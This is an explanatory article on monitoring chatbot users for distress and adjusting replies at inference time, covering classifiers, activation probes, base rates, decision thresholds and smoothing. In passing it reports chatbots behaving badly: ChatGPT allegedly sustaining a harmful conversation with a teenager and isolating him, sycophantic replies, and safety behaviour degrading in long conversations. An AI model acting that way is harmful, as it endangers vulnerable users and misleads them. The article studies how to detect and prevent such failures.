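# Controlling a language model's behavior at inference time from signals about the user's state

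## The control loop, from a user's words to a changed reply

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are large language models that answer typed messages in ordinary prose. Some of their users are in acute distress, becoming dependent on the chatbot, or losing touch with reality. During a conversation, a developer's software can check for signs of these conditions and change how the model words its reply, switch to a different model, or involve a human. This is called inference-time control because it happens during inference, when a finished model produces text, rather than during training, when the developer sets the model's internal numbers.

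People confided in chatbots long before today's chatbots existed. ELIZA, a simple program from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) recall in *Speech and Language Processing* that its users held conversations so personal that they asked its creator to leave the room. In 2025, companies turned to detecting users' distress and acting on it. That summer, OpenAI admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognize delusion or emotional dependency, and said it was developing detection tools.

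On August 26, 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had carried on a harmful conversation with him for months and kept him from turning to family and friends (Arshad, 2025). The complaint also alleged that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits before one San Francisco judge (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

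On the day of the Raine filing, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) listed safeguards the company meant to improve. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described plans to move conversations to a different model when they showed acute distress, and to alert parents when their teenagers were in acute distress.

### How a model produces a reply

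Given any text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The software then samples one token (draws it at random according to these probabilities), adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A reply of several paragraphs takes hundreds of these rounds, and each token becomes part of the input for all later ones.

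The computation runs through a neural network, whose weights are the numbers that training fixes. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and they are the same for every user. The activations are the numbers that the network computes from each text on the way to its probabilities, so they differ between conversations and from token to token.

Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* divides text generation into two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole context at once. The context includes the user's latest message, the earlier messages and replies, and usually, at the top, a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the developer. The system prompt on Claude.ai, for instance, includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations. In the second phase, decode, the model produces the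 reply one token at a time.

An outside system can intervene at several points along this path without changing the weights. Before prefill, it can send the conversation to a different model or add text to the context. While the network computes, the system can alter the activations, but this requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents another firm's model usually lacks. When the software picks the next token, the system can change settings such as how much randomness to allow, how heavily to penalize repetition and when to stop. Once a reply exists, a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) can block it, as ChatGPT's classifiers do with replies that break its safety training. The application can also leave the reply unchanged and show the user something next to it, or bring in a human.

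Inference-time alignment is the use of such methods to make a model's output fit human wishes. *PITA* (2025) gives two reasons for its appeal: it avoids the cost of retraining, and it can work on models whose weights are inaccessible. The paper's method runs a small guiding model beside the frozen one and adjusts the token probabilities as the reply is generated. Many inference-time methods, however, sample candidate replies and keep the one that scores best. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out that their performance depends on the frozen model's ability to write good candidates. If a model rarely produces a good answer to a despairing user, choosing among its answers will help little.

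### The parts of the loop

An invented case shows what the parts of the control loop have to do. Starting late one night, a user sends a chatbot forty messages over a few hours. Early on, she mentions that she has lost her job. Later, she writes that she has hardly slept all week. Later still, between questions about a phone bill and a television series, she writes that she doesn't see much point in things. Then she asks for help with her CV.

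Nothing in that last message is alarming. People apply for jobs when they are getting over a bad month, but a person in danger might also do so out of habit, or because someone told her to. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. If the chatbot answers with a crisis line, a user who is merely tired gets no CV and may stop mentioning how she feels. But if it only tidies up the employment history, it may miss the one moment that night when a user in danger would have talked.

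| Part of the loop | What it is | In the CV case |
|---|---|---|
| User state | The user's actual condition | Worn out and discouraged, or thinking of suicide; the messages fit either |
| Monitor | The classifier, probe or judging model that examines the conversation | A classifier that scores the whole transcript after each message |
| Wellbeing signal | The monitor's measurement, which the system takes as evidence of the state | A risk score of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
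| Decision rule | The rule that turns the signal into a choice of action and strength | Below 0.3 do nothing, from 0.3 act mildly, from 0.8 involve a human |
| Control mechanism | The means of changing what the user receives: decoding, steering, added context, routing or handoff | Whichever of the five the developer has built |
| Reply | What the user receives | Help with the CV, perhaps with a question about the sleepless week |
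| Next message | The user's answer, which the monitor scores in its turn | "I'm fine, just tired", or silence |

The loop closes when the changed reply affects the user and her next message changes the signal. At turn *t*, let *h* be the user's state, *x* her message, *s* the signal, *a* the action and *y* the reply. The monitor M computes *s*(*t*) from all messages and replies up to *x*(*t*). The decision rule R sets *a*(*t*) = R(*s*(*t*)), and the model produces *y*(*t*) from the conversation and the action. The user's next state *h*(*t*+1) depends on *h*(*t*), on *y*(*t*) and on everything else in her life, and her next message depends on *h*(*t*+1). The state *h* is never an input to M or R. The system has only her words as evidence of it, so if she says less, the signal may improve even though her state has not.

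A standard tool for this situation in dialogue systems research is the partially observable Markov decision process. The system keeps a probability for each state the user might be in and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. *Aura* (2026) describes a research system that applies this method to users' emotions, using its estimate to switch small sets of additional weights on and off while the model is still writing. Most earlier systems adapted only once per turn, so they couldn't adjust if the user's state shifted during a long reply.

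Commercial loops are simpler. Anthropic says that a classifier on Claude.ai scans active conversations for possible suicidal thinking. When it flags one, the user sees a banner offering a helpline or a chat with a trained professional. The classifier also flags fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm, so a novelist writing such a scene can trigger it without having suicidal thoughts.

### The user's state, the model's "emotions" and the model's behavior

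Language models have internal representations of emotion that are easily mistaken for a reading of the user. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied these representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, averaged the model's activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all of them. The result for each emotion was a direction in the model's activations, called an emotion vector. These vectors are active where the concept of that emotion is relevant to the text, but they do not imply that the model feels anything.

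To find out whose emotion the vectors registered, the researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood one would expect of the reply, such as an angry complaint that the last answer was useless. They compared the activations at the end of the user's message with those at the marker that opens the model's turn, and found the two almost unrelated (correlation 0.11). The activations at the marker predicted the emotional tone of the coming reply better (0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (0.59). A strong "calm" activation at the start of a reply is therefore evidence about the tone of the reply, not evidence that the user is calm.

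Readings taken over the user's own words also need care. In another test, the "terrified" vector rose when the user cheerfully described something medically dangerous and claimed to feel great. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation rather than the emotion the user expressed. That assessment may be more useful for a monitor.

The vectors also reflect the current passage, not a running record of any one person's mood, so the request for a CV could in principle register as only that. Some context does carry over. When a message began by calling a marriage "hard" or "good" and continued with identical sentences about an anniversary party, the two versions still produced different activity in the network's later layers, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply. That test used a single message, and it is not known whether a remark about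 seeing no point in things would persist in the same way through dozens more.

A model's internal representations can change its behavior, meaning what it writes or does. When the researchers strengthened the "blissful" vector while the model considered an activity, the model's preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. Strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. A developer can therefore change a model's behavior this way without learning anything new about the user.

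The term "closed loop" can cause the same confusion. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) uses it for a system that gives a chatbot a simulated mood, updates the mood during the dialogue, and writes it into the prompt for the next reply. The loop runs through the chatbot's mood, and the evaluation used scripted dialogues with no human participants.

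### Inference-time control and training

Developers also train models to respond well without outside help. In one stage of training, preference alignment, the developer supplies pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make replies like the chosen ones more probable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on an update to GPT-5 that more than 170 clinicians helped prepare. In an automated test on over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of replies that met the company's guidelines rose from 77% to 91%. The test did not measure how users fared afterward, so any benefit to them is an inference.

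Training applies to every conversation, including those in which no monitor would have raised an alarm, but it has been less dependable in long ones. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic's tests, run without the system prompt to see what the trained model does by itself, fit this account. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of scenarios that ran over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.7% and 78%. The two tests posed different problems, so length may not explain the whole gap. Developers have also been narrowing it. OpenAI estimated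 that its October 2025 models stayed above 95% reliability in long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

Training also gives every user much the same model. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more against users. When Anthropic tested its models by having them continue older conversations in which an earlier Claude may have been telling people what they wanted to hear, Haiku 4.5 changed course 37% of the time, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5. But testers sometimes found Haiku's pushback excessive. A control that responds to a signal could make the model push back more only in conversations that call for it. This is the main argument for adding such a control to a well-trained model, but it depends on how accurate the signal is.

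Controls outside the model also have practical advantages. A developer can rewrite a system prompt or move a threshold without a new training run, and only the surrounding product can show a banner, switch models or notify a parent. Training can make these controls work better. When OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short notes about warning signs from earlier conversations, it also trained the model to use them.

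An outside control fails when its monitor fails. OpenAI found that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The company began adjusting the thresholds.

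## Signals of the user's state and how often they are wrong

A monitor can raise a false alarm by flagging a user who is not in the state, or it can miss a user who is. Researchers measure misses by sensitivity (or recall), the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and false alarms by specificity, the share of other conversations that it leaves unflagged. The chance that a particular flag is right, called the positive predictive value or precision, also depends on the base rate, the share of conversations in which the state is present.

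All these figures depend on someone's judgment of which users were in the state. For chat transcripts, a clinician usually makes that judgment from the same text the monitor is given. A perfect score therefore means only that the monitor's output matched the clinician's judgment, which may itself be wrong.

States also differ in how much text it takes to reveal them. A user can disclose an acute state, such as suicidal intent, in one message. Dependence on the chatbot develops over weeks, as a change in how someone copes and whom they turn to, so one message is rarely enough to show it. The best-measured error rates are for acute states.

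### Classifiers and judging models

A text classifier learns from labeled examples. Many classifiers first turn a message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compute a score from those numbers. This takes little enough computation to run on every message, but it works best on language that resembles the training examples. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the conversation and a written definition of the state, then assesses whether the state is present. It takes more computation, but it can consider more context, and a developer can change what it looks for by rewriting the definition. Both methods can show that a user's words fit a description of the state, but not what the user has left out.

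*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested how well models sort messages into six types of crisis: suicidal thinking, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. Four experts and three models from 2024 and 2025 labeled the same 206 messages, with "no crisis" as a seventh option. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, averaged 0.645 with the experts, higher than the experts' average of 0.553 with one another.

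The model therefore did about as well as anyone can measure, given how often the experts disagreed with each other. They disagreed mostly when distinguishing an anxiety crisis or risk-taking from no crisis. When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" 50% of the time, compared with 42% between the model and an expert. For risk-taking and no crisis, the model and the experts disagreed more (52%) than the experts did among themselves (36%). Confusion between the remaining types was rare. Because experts often disagree about acute anxiety, a signal for it has a weaker basis than a signal for suicidal thinking.

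A model that can label a crisis may still answer it badly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez also collected replies from five models to about 2,000 messages. When users asked for dangerous information without saying why, the models were more likely to answer in a neutral, factual way, even though models could label such messages as signs of a crisis. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that a model had an 85% chance of acknowledging the risk in its first reply when the prompt mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but only a 27% chance when it mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The odds of an acknowledgment rose by 62% with roughly every two further turns. A model may detect a risk without mentioning it, so these rates are weak evidence of what it could detect if asked directly. But they show that a developer cannot infer the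 user's state from the chatbot's replies, which is one reason to run a separate monitor.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The most detailed evidence from a product in use concerns Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 Ash conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. The audit covered only suicide and self-harm. Slingshot was checking its own product, and four of the paper's six authors work there.

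Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is trained to recognize risk and give out crisis resources, such as the US helpline number 988. A separate classifier checks the user's messages without access to the chatbot's replies or internal state. An embedding model first flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks those flags. If it confirms a flag, a banner with crisis resources appears on the screen.

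To find cases that the classifier had missed, the researchers ran an LLM judge four times on every conversation. The judge flagged 800 conversations, and the classifier had flagged 456 of the same ones. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot had given crisis resources anyway. The three exceptions all involved self-harm:

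- One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session.
- In another conversation, the chatbot got the user to commit to contacting a person but named no helpline.
- In the last, it calmed the user without offering resources, which the user had received a week earlier and received again three days later.

The audit does not establish what share of cases the classifier misses, because clinicians did not review the 456 conversations that both systems flagged. If all 456 were genuine cases, the classifier missed 80 of 536, or 15%, but the true share could be much higher. Clinicians who did not know the judge's or the classifier's verdicts found 6 cases in a random sample of 600 conversations, or 1%. At that rate, 20,000 conversations would contain about 200 cases, and 80 misses would be 40% of them. This is a rough estimate because it is based on only six cases.

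On the same sample, the judge flagged all 6 true cases. Because there were so few, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594 conversations. That is a specificity of 99.2%, but it means only 6 of the 11 flags (55%) were correct. Stamatis and colleagues chose this balance because clinicians would review the flags and could discard the false alarms. A system that changed its reply at every flag would act on the false alarms too.

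One Ash user had a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things such as suicidal thoughts or a self-harm scar, and colors stood for the level of risk. Black meant thinking about it intensely, and red meant being about to do it. The user later sent messages that referred only to the shapes and colors, without explicitly mentioning suicide or self-harm, and the classifier did not trigger. The chatbot recognized the code and gave crisis resources. A monitor can recognize such a code only if its input includes the messages that explain it.

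### What a flag is worth when cases are rare

The judge's 6 correct flags out of 11 came from an app for mental health, where about 1% of conversations were cases. On a general-purpose chatbot, where most people want help with homework or code, cases are rarer, and the same judge would be right less often. Let *p* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity, and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is one minus the specificity. Then:

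positive predictive value = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The judge's false-alarm rate was 5 in 594, or 0.84%. Suppose it screens 100,000 conversations and catches every case. At a base rate of 1%, it flags 1,000 cases and about 833 other conversations, so 55% of its flags are right. At a base rate of 0.1%, it flags 100 cases but still flags about 841 other conversations, so only 11% of its flags are right.

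| Base rate | Cases in 100,000 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right, if the judge catches every case | Share of flags that are right, if it catches 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 833 | 55% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 841 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 841 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 842 | 1% | 0.6% |

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how common such conversations are on ChatGPT. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users and in 0.01% of messages, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared among 0.15% of users and in 0.03% of messages. If a monitor had the Ash judge's error rates on single ChatGPT messages, about 6%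 of its flags for suicidal thinking and about 1% of its flags for psychosis or mania would be correct. These two percentages are only illustrative, because the Ash judge's error rates were measured on whole conversations and may not carry over to ChatGPT messages.

A small percentage of a large user base is still many people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports over 400 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 400 million is 600,000.

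The prevalence estimates themselves come from imperfect detection. If a state appears in 1 message in 10,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would double the count. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

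When cases are this rare, reducing false alarms improves a monitor more than raising its sensitivity. At a base rate of 0.05%, a monitor that caught every case would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% for half of its flags to be right. That is roughly a seventeenth of the Ash judge's rate. A developer can also use a monitor that needs little compute to select conversations for one that needs more, which raises the base rate that the second monitor faces.

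### Probes on the model's activations

A probe is a natural candidate for the low-compute monitor because it reads activations that the chatbot computes anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This category is much broader than distress, although one of their six test sets dealt with mental health. The probes used activations from a single layer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and learned from examples that GPT-4o had written. Probes that combined the activations of all tokens did better than one that used only the last token. The best probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the compute.

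McKenzie and colleagues then set the threshold so that 1% of low-stakes conversations raised a false alarm. At that setting, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of those flagged by the probe would be high-stakes, compared with about 36% of those flagged by the language model. They conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

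They propose a cascade in which the probe scores every conversation and a language model rechecks those with the least certain scores. For a given computing budget, this did better than either monitor alone. However, half of their test conversations were high-stakes, and the cascade rechecked the conversations with scores nearest the median. On a real chatbot the median conversation is ordinary, so a developer would need a different selection rule. The researchers also removed conversations whose stakes GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which might well have included a request for help with a CV after a night of discouraged remarks.

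Other work has trained probes on emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that models of all sizes represent whether a text is emotional in their early layers. Probes can identify which of eight emotions the text expresses only in the middle and late layers, and how accurately they do so depends on the model's size. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that emotion stays detectable after hundreds of tokens, but that is only a few paragraphs, far less than the forty messages in the CV case. The work on Claude's emotion vectors also showed that an emotion in the text is not necessarily the user's own. Probes also require access to the model's internals.

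### Voice and wearable devices

Speech carries tone and pace, which a transcript loses. In principle, a flat voice could show that someone who says "I'm fine" is not. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) explains that developers built and tested most speech-emotion systems on controlled recordings, often of actors, and that everyday speech is much harder. A 2025 research challenge used podcast recordings and eight categories: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. *Lessons Learnt* (2025) reports that the challenge's baseline system classified 47.5% of recordings correctly, and the paper's best system 60.5%. The best system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was only 0.355 when averaged equally over the eight emotions, so it must have done poorly on the less common ones.

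Wearable devices measure the body's reactions, such as changes in heart rate and skin temperature. *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a classifier recognized 83% of episodes of physical stress but only 50% of episodes of psychological stress, misclassifying the other half as rest. This limits its use for a chatbot, which can ignore stress from exercise but would need to detect psychological stress.

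Measuring these signals in daily life adds further problems. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025) found that some participants wore their wrist devices too loosely, which can degrade the signal. The study had to check its detector against the wearers' own reports of stress, counting a detection as correct if it came within ten minutes of a report. But people's bodies react differently to the same source of stress, and *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* (2025) notes that people's own reports do not always match the measurements. When the two disagree, it is unclear which is wrong. None of these experiments connected a voice or body signal to a chatbot, so any benefit to the control loop is an inference.

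### Slow states, usage patterns and self-report

To study slow changes, researchers have to combine many weak signals from the same person. Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and MIT, did this with 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. The other twenty are narrower, and each runs only if a relevant broad classifier returns a yes. This order reduces computation because most conversations have little emotional content. Twelve of the narrower classifiers cover the user's messages (for instance, whether the user is seeking support), six cover the chatbot's messages (for instance, whether it uses a pet name), and two cover an exchange between them.

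In one version of the method, a narrow classifier counts as activated for the whole conversation if it fires on any one message, so longer conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly fires on 1% of messages and its errors are independent, a 40-message conversation has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers point out this bias and adjust for it in a separate analysis.

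One study followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, analyzing text transcripts but not tone of voice. For each user with at least 14 days of activity, it calculated the share of each day's conversations that activated a classifier and fitted a straight line to see whether that share rose or fell. The share stayed flat or fell for most users but rose for a small group. Most users rarely or never activated most of the classifiers, while a few did so in more than half of their conversations. The method could not show whether the chatbot or something else in a user's life had caused a rise.

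Phang and colleagues regard the classifiers as a way to describe patterns across users, not as a precise reading of any one conversation. They checked the classifiers against a small set of internal examples and survey answers from about 400 users. People who called ChatGPT a friend activated the classifiers more often. This evidence supports using the classifiers in research, but a live system that acts on individual users needs a stricter test.

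Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversations from Character.AI and Replika, which are companion apps designed for friendship or romance. They labeled the conversations for 14 behaviors associated with emotional overreliance. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but only 9.8% of the users' messages contained any. Signs of harm, such as distress or loss of confidence, appeared in 10.5% of the conversations. A monitor that treated every overreliance behavior as harm would usually be wrong. The paper recommends acting on recurring and compounding patterns.

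Language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviors satisfactorily, at least in the best of several set-ups. The F1 score reached 0.957 for claims of exclusivity, but it was zero in every set-up for two behaviors: compulsively returning to the chatbot, and feeling no need to talk to other people. These two are arguably the closest to what people mean by dependence. The sample contained few examples of either, and when someone opens an app may be better evidence of compulsive return than anything they write. The researchers also removed 41 role-play transcripts by hand, a step that a live monitor would have to automate. Even this study covered little of the slow process itself, because the median chat history among the 63 participants with usable timestamps spanned a tenth of a day.

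A company can easily record usage patterns, such as how often and how long someone uses its chatbot. In a 28-day trial with 981 participants, Phang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer tended to socialize less by the end than at the start. The correlation was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. This correlation is too weak to single out individuals, and someone who uses a chatbot all day for work may be well.

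What people use a chatbot for appears to be more informative than how often they use it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults about their motives for using AI and surveyed them again a year later. Stronger motives of every kind predicted more problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with their lives. They estimated the link through emotional purposes, such as managing feelings, at 0.32 in standardized units, and the link through frequency of use at 0.10.

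Suh and colleagues suggest that companies could estimate users' purpose from their logs, but their study used questionnaires. It measured purpose and problematic use in the same survey, so it cannot show which came first. Serious problems were also rare in the sample, with only seven participants scoring above the midpoint of the scale. People who had reported a mental-health condition were more likely to drop out.

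Self-report is the only one of these signals in which users describe their own condition. It is useful for states that change slowly and for checking other signals, but someone in a crisis is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, and someone who wants to avoid an intervention can give false answers. Standard questions may also not match what people mean by dependence. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) on average disagreed with statements from existing scales, and their own accounts differed from those scales, particularly on time spent.

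Repeated self-reports can also make a closed loop's interventions seem more effective than they are. In the ChatGPT trial, people with high initial scores on loneliness, socialization, dependence or problematic use tended to have lower scores at the end. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, because an unusually high score is partly chance and the next one tends to be nearer the average. If a system intervenes when a signal peaks, the signal will often improve afterward even if the intervention did nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites OpenAI's estimate for emotional attachment, describes the evidence on chatbots and mental health as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

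### Monitoring the chatbot instead of the user

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, Microsoft, 2026) proposes measuring the chatbot's behavior instead of the user's state. Psychological harm depends on circumstances the monitor can't observe and may build up over many conversations, whereas the chatbot's replies are fully visible and under the developer's control. The paper therefore defines eight behaviors that could plausibly contribute to harm. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, human experience, a physical body or emotions. The other four are encouraging the user's attachment, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising unconditional agreement, and helping to violate someone else's privacy.

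The researchers trained their detectors on 47,062 mostly synthetic test replies, which language models had labeled. Their best system is a cascade in which a simple classifier on embeddings picks out possible cases and an LLM judge must confirm them. On replies that a human had labeled, its precision averaged 0.86 and its recall 0.76 across the eight behaviors. On a sample from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the classifier cut judge calls by 97.1%.

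A manual check found that 96.6% of the cascade's flags were right on replies from people's delusion-related conversations with chatbots. The estimate for Replika conversations was 76.3%, with a wide margin of error. Role-play was a particular difficulty there. Used alone, the judge flagged 26.7% of replies as claims to have a body, and most of these replies contained stage directions between asterisks. The researchers could not tell whether the judge had misread fiction or the classifiers had missed real claims.

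In the delusion-related conversations, once the cascade had flagged a behavior, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to flag the same behavior in the next reply. A developer could use runs of flags to distinguish a chatbot that is drifting from one that made a single odd remark. Whether these runs predict harm to users is unknown, and Akpinar and colleagues say that nobody should use the detections to judge individual users.

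This approach exposes less private information and avoids guesses about anyone's mental health, but it can't identify who needs help. In the CV case, a chatbot that politely tidied up the employment history would show none of the eight behaviors, whether the user was tired or in danger. The trial of ChatGPT's voice mode also suggests that a chatbot's emotional cues can change without a matching change in the user's. The chatbot showed more emotional cues with a more engaging personality than with a neutral one, but users' cues did not clearly increase. A monitor that checks only the user can miss problems in the chatbot's behavior, such as repeatedly telling a cheerful user that it understands her better than her friends do.

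## Deciding when to act, how strongly and to what end

A monitor's output affects the model's behavior only when a decision rule links it to an action. In the CV case, the monitor gave a risk score of 0.4, and the rule was to take mild action from 0.3 and involve a human from 0.8. Those cut-offs were arbitrary. A developer can derive better ones by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss.

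### A threshold for each action

Let *p* be the estimated probability that the user is in the state, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the system acts, it does harm only when the user is not in the state, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss

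Adding *p* × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

act when *p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of acting mistakenly and the harm of failing to act, so the units can be arbitrary. In one invented example, showing a helpline banner to someone who doesn't need it is a small nuisance, while failing to show it to someone in danger could be disastrous. If the two harms have weights of 1 and 99, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. In another, the chatbot can alert a relative, but a mistaken alert exposes a private conversation and may teach the user never to confide in the chatbot again. If the weights are 20 and 80, the threshold is 20%.

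Suppose that a user has a 5% chance of being in danger. Showing the banner has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 4.95 for withholding it, so the system should show it. Alerting the relative has an expected loss of 19, compared with 4 for staying silent, so the system should not alert them. Because the same probability can justify one action but not another, each control mechanism needs its own threshold.

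The formula assumes that *p* is a true probability, meaning that 40% of conversations that score 0.4 should involve the state. Many monitors are trained on data in which half the examples are positive, so their scores are far too high for a population in which cases are rare. If the 0.4 in the CV case came from such a monitor and the base rate was 1%, the corrected probability would be about 0.7%, which is too low to justify even the banner.

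The threshold also assumes that the action works. If an action prevents only a fraction *e* of the harm, the threshold rises to C_false / (C_false + *e* × C_miss). For example, a banner that helps one in five of the people who need it should appear when the probability that the user needs it reaches 4.8%, rather than 1%.

Deciding how bad each kind of error is requires a moral judgment, and the errors harm different parties. An unnecessary alert harms the user, while a miss may expose the company to a lawsuit. A company that counted only its own losses would set its thresholds too low and interrupt many people who are well.

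### Smoothing the signal

The rule receives a new score after every message, and scores for single messages jump about. One remedy is to average them over time. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, describe a therapy chatbot with an animated face, designed for use under a clinician's supervision. After each message, a language model scores six emotions from 0 to 1. "Nobody cares about me", for example, might score 0.6 for sadness and 0.3 each for anger and fear. The system then updates a running value for each emotion:

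new value = 0.6 × current message + 0.4 × previous value

Suppose the sadness value is 0.2 and the next message scores 0.9. The new value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the message after that scores 0.1, the value falls to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.62, or about 0.31. At the end of a session, Mind Companion merges the running value into a long-term value, with a weight of 0.4 on the session just finished. The next session starts from the updated long-term value.

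The weights determine how quickly earlier messages lose their influence. A message accounts for 60% of the running value when it arrives, 24% one message later and under 4% after three. In the CV case, the remark about not seeing much point in things would have had almost no effect on the value after a few questions about the phone bill. A developer could make earlier messages count for longer by giving the current message a weight of only 0.1, but then it would take six messages in a row scoring 0.9 to raise the value from 0.2 to above 0.5.

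Mind Companion puts its smoothed emotion values into the prompt for the next reply. A system that instead uses such a value to switch a mechanism on and off can still switch too often, changing its manner from one reply to the next. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, setting a higher threshold for switching on than for switching off. Thermostats use it to avoid starting and stopping the heating every minute. The table continues the sadness example, starting from 0.2, with invented thresholds.

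| Message score | Smoothed value | One threshold at 0.5 | On at 0.6, off at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | on | on |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | off | on |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | on | on |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | off | on |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | off | off |

With two thresholds, the mechanism switches off only after two calm messages in a row, but this also makes false alarms last longer.

### Levels, locks and signs that no one should average

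Averaging suits moods, which come and go. It is a poor fit for a statement of suicidal intent, because three cheerful messages afterward do not cancel it. Mind Companion therefore keeps its safety check apart from the smoothing. A language model sorts each of the user's statements into one of three categories:

- **Safe.** The conversation continues.
- **Unsafe to interact.** The user appears to have active delusions, hallucinations or mania. The system gives a fixed reply suggesting that talking to an AI may not help at the moment. The user can carry on, and the check continues.
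- **Crisis.** The user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm. The system ends the conversation, displays emergency numbers, and stays locked until a clinician has reviewed the case.

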